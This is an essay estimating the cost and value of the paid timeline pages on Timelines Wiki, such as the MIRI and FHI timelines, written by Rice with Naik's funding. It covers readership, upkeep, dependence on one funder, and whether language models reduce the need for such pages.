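Between 2015 and June 2025 Naik paid Rice $45,787 in stipends and $31,151 for specific tasks, or about $1.47 in stipends for every dollar of task pay. If the stipends are divided among the tasks in proportion to their pay, a $2 row cost about $4.94 and the FHI page about $741. This is a rough estimate, because Rice spent much of his time on programming and on reading unrelated to timelines.

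Running the site has cost slightly more than Rice's pages, with entries for hosting, maintenance and programming on the wiki adding up to about $2,763. Rice's ledger doesn't give the cost of the wiki as a whole. It leaves out Naik's own writing, which probably makes up most of the 8,429 bytes added to the MIRI page between the first version and the start of Rice's first paid update. Sebastian Sanchez, who wrote most of the wiki's timelines, has a separate payment record, as a working list on Timelines Wiki shows.

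The prices also depend on how little Rice was willing to work for. Naik paid him $4.375 an hour for the last MIRI update and $9.50 an hour for reviewing the AI safety timeline in 2021. Two other clients paid him about $15 an hour for research. If the FHI page did take 40 hours, it would cost $600 at that rate. A funder paying a professional researcher $50 an hour would spend $2,000, or about $13 per row.

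### Rice's case for timelines

Rice argues that writing a timeline is a good first step in understanding a subject, because the writer can read in any order and still end up with a chronological account. Someone who starts out confused can build a decent history piece by piece. He calls this a form of "due diligence" and thinks many people skip it, then stay confused because they never learned the basic events.

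Second, he argues that a finished timeline helps answer questions, as his CFAR page once did, although he doesn't say how much of the answer came from the page.

Both arguments are mainly about benefits to the writer. That may be enough reason for Rice to write timelines, but a funder would also want to know what other people get out of them. Rice thought there was demand for his AI Watch database because annual reviews of AI safety research and a blog post on the field's funding were popular. He gives no similar evidence for the timelines.

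A timeline doesn't need many readers to repay its cost. If the FHI page cost $741 and a reader's time is worth $30 an hour, the page has to save its readers about 25 hours in total, or ten minutes each for 150 people. That seems achievable over the eight years since Rice finished it, though wrong dates that mislead readers count against the total.

### Who uses them?

The CFAR page has some of the best evidence of use, although it cost only $50. Rice used it to answer a question, and Anna Salamon of CFAR read it closely enough to email Naik a correction. The main evidence for the MIRI page is its citation in the EA Forum's entry on the institute. The entry covers facts such as MIRI's founders and its change of name, which readers could easily find elsewhere. The timeline may have saved the entry's editors a little time, but they probably didn't need it.

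Naik and Rice have put some effort into finding and counting readers. In April 2018, the month after the FHI announcement drew no comments, Naik paid Rice $119 for 19 hours of thinking about how to improve the wiki's content and attract more engagement. One result was a Reddit forum for the wiki, where Rice posted regularly. Naik has also paid Rice $474, more than Rice earned for the MIRI page, for work on a public site with visitor statistics for several websites. The wiki's front page also shows some page views.

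Page views and citations are weak evidence of value, though. A donor who found the row on GiveWell's 2012 decision not to recommend MIRI might think harder about a large gift. That could justify the whole cost of the MIRI page without showing up in the statistics, while a thousand other visitors might learn nothing. A funder would learn more by asking a few grantmakers, journalists and new researchers whether they had used a timeline and what they would have done without it. When Rice asked LessWrong's readers in 2021, only one described a use for such a page.

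### Who keeps the pages up to date?

A timeline of an active organization starts to go out of date as soon as the writer stops updating it. Timelines Wiki's focused coverage of MIRI ends in November 2021, before the institute turned toward policy, so the page is weakest on the years a new reader is most likely to ask about.

Rice's March 2019 update cost $27 and covered a little over a year, so an annual update would be cheap even at several times that price. The main obstacle is finding someone who wants to do it year after year. Rice also found it hard to recruit contributors willing to put in a lot of work for another wiki he founded, on how to choose between charitable causes.

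FHI's closure makes its timeline a better purchase in this respect. Someone could fill the gaps once and then leave the page mostly alone.

### What happens if Naik stops paying?

Naik's stipends and task payments make up about 96 percent of the $79,996 in earnings that the ledger lists for Rice. Rice's total from all sources fell from $27,405 for 2017 to $397 for 2024, of which $275 was for running the wiki. He was last paid for writing a timeline in August 2022, for rows he had added by April 2021.

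Another source of money appeared in 2022. Rice's ledger has entries for meetings that year about timelines that Sanchez was writing "for the Future Fund Regranting Program". The Future Fund, part of FTX's foundation, used this program to invite outsiders to recommend grants, which it then reviewed and paid for. The last of these meetings was on 22 October, a few weeks before FTX collapsed. The ledger doesn't show the amount of money.

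Relying on one person also raises the question of independence. Naik, the main funder of the MIRI timeline, had done contract work for MIRI with Luke Muehlhauser, beginning in January 2014. This doesn't seem to have made the page flattering, since it has rows on the 2009 theft and on GiveWell's criticism.

Rice later worked for one of his subjects too, spending about 40 hours in July and August 2019 helping FHI with recruitment. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which collaborated with FHI, paid him $594. He had already written timelines of both organizations, so somebody at FHI evidently knew the author of its timeline.

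### Rice's question about renewed grants

Independent workers who want more than one source of money can apply to funders such as the Long-Term Future Fund. In 2020 or early 2021, Rice asked the fund's managers on the EA Forum how they planned to help independent researchers and projects "stay in existence". As far as he could tell, the fund had made few second or third grants to the same people. He asked whether most grantees had a solid plan for when the money ran out, and what they usually did then.

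Rice thought the fund was valuable for giving people an alternative to academia, established organizations and Patreon, where supporters pay creators directly. But he worried that people would return to safer jobs because one grant was not enough to live on for long. He was asking about independent work in general and didn't mention timelines.

Rice's list of comments on the forum includes his question but not other people's replies. It also shows that the subject came up again in August 2022, when a post asking grantees how they structure their finances and careers linked to his question. That post has 159 points, more than twice as many as the AI safety timeline received on LessWrong.

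Even renewed grants would suit only some of the work on timelines. They could pay for a new page or a thorough revision, but a $27 update isn't worth the trouble of an application. A small yearly payment for maintaining several pages would make more sense, much like Naik's payments for running the site.

### Other histories that people have tried to fund

In March 2017 Peter Hurford, who wrote on the EA Forum, paid Rice $570 for 38 hours of research into the history of philanthropy. The project was about "hits-based giving", in which a funder accepts many failures for the sake of a few big successes. Rice and Hurford could not complete it because there was too little data. A timeline is a safer purchase because even an unfinished one is of some use.

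Johan Fredrikzon, a historian of ideas at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, has a more ambitious plan to study how people came to see AI as an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. In *The History of AI as X-risk*, an application on Manifund, a website where people publicly ask for grants, he seeks funding for a month's work on a grant proposal for a research project of two to three years. He intends to argue that this belief about AI was not inevitable and is not a distraction from other risks. As of May 2026 the application was awaiting a signed grant agreement, so he had apparently found a funder.

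That would pay only for the planning. If the larger proposal failed, Fredrikzon wrote, he would revise it or look for other partners. *A History of AI X-Risk*, on Manifund, is his separate application for a book, which he said would be hard to find time for without funding. *Developing a Course on AI x-risk*, his earlier request, sought $30,000 for a university course and raised $10,000.

That $10,000 would have paid for 33 pages at the price of the FHI timeline, or about 13 with a share of the stipends included. But the AI safety page on Timelines Wiki covers part of Fredrikzon's subject in a single row of its big picture. The row describes how, between 2013 and 2022, AI safety entered the mainstream and separated from transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology. It lists new organizations and a change in funding. A historian would have to explain why the separation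 happened and whether it could have gone otherwise, using letters and interviews as well as web pages. Fredrikzon could use the timeline to find events to investigate, but it would not replace much of his research.

### Do language models make paid timelines unnecessary?

Language models can now search the web and draft a footnoted table of dated events. This weakens the case for paying someone to write a first version, even at $2 per row. It also weakens Rice's argument about learning, because a writer who asks a model for the table skips the slow work that was supposed to clear up the confusion.

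Someone still has to check the rows, and the wiki has done this poorly, as the errors on the MIRI page show. The AI safety page's row for 2013 to 2022 lists the Future of Life Institute and OpenAI twice each as new organizations. Naik has long been interested in how models perform, and in April 2023 he paid Rice $11.50 to try prompts from his LessWrong post "To err is neural", a selection of his ChatGPT conversations, on a newer version of ChatGPT.

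Models can also help with checking, for example by comparing each row with its source. They are less useful for facts that nobody has published. Labenz's recollections reached the MIRI page because she shared them privately.

A funder would therefore probably do better to pay for corrections to the MIRI and FHI pages, and for interviews with people who worked at those organizations, than for more timelines of the same kind. Checking the MIRI page's roughly 220 rows at five minutes each would take about 18 hours. At $15 an hour, that would cost about $275, slightly more than Naik paid for the first version.
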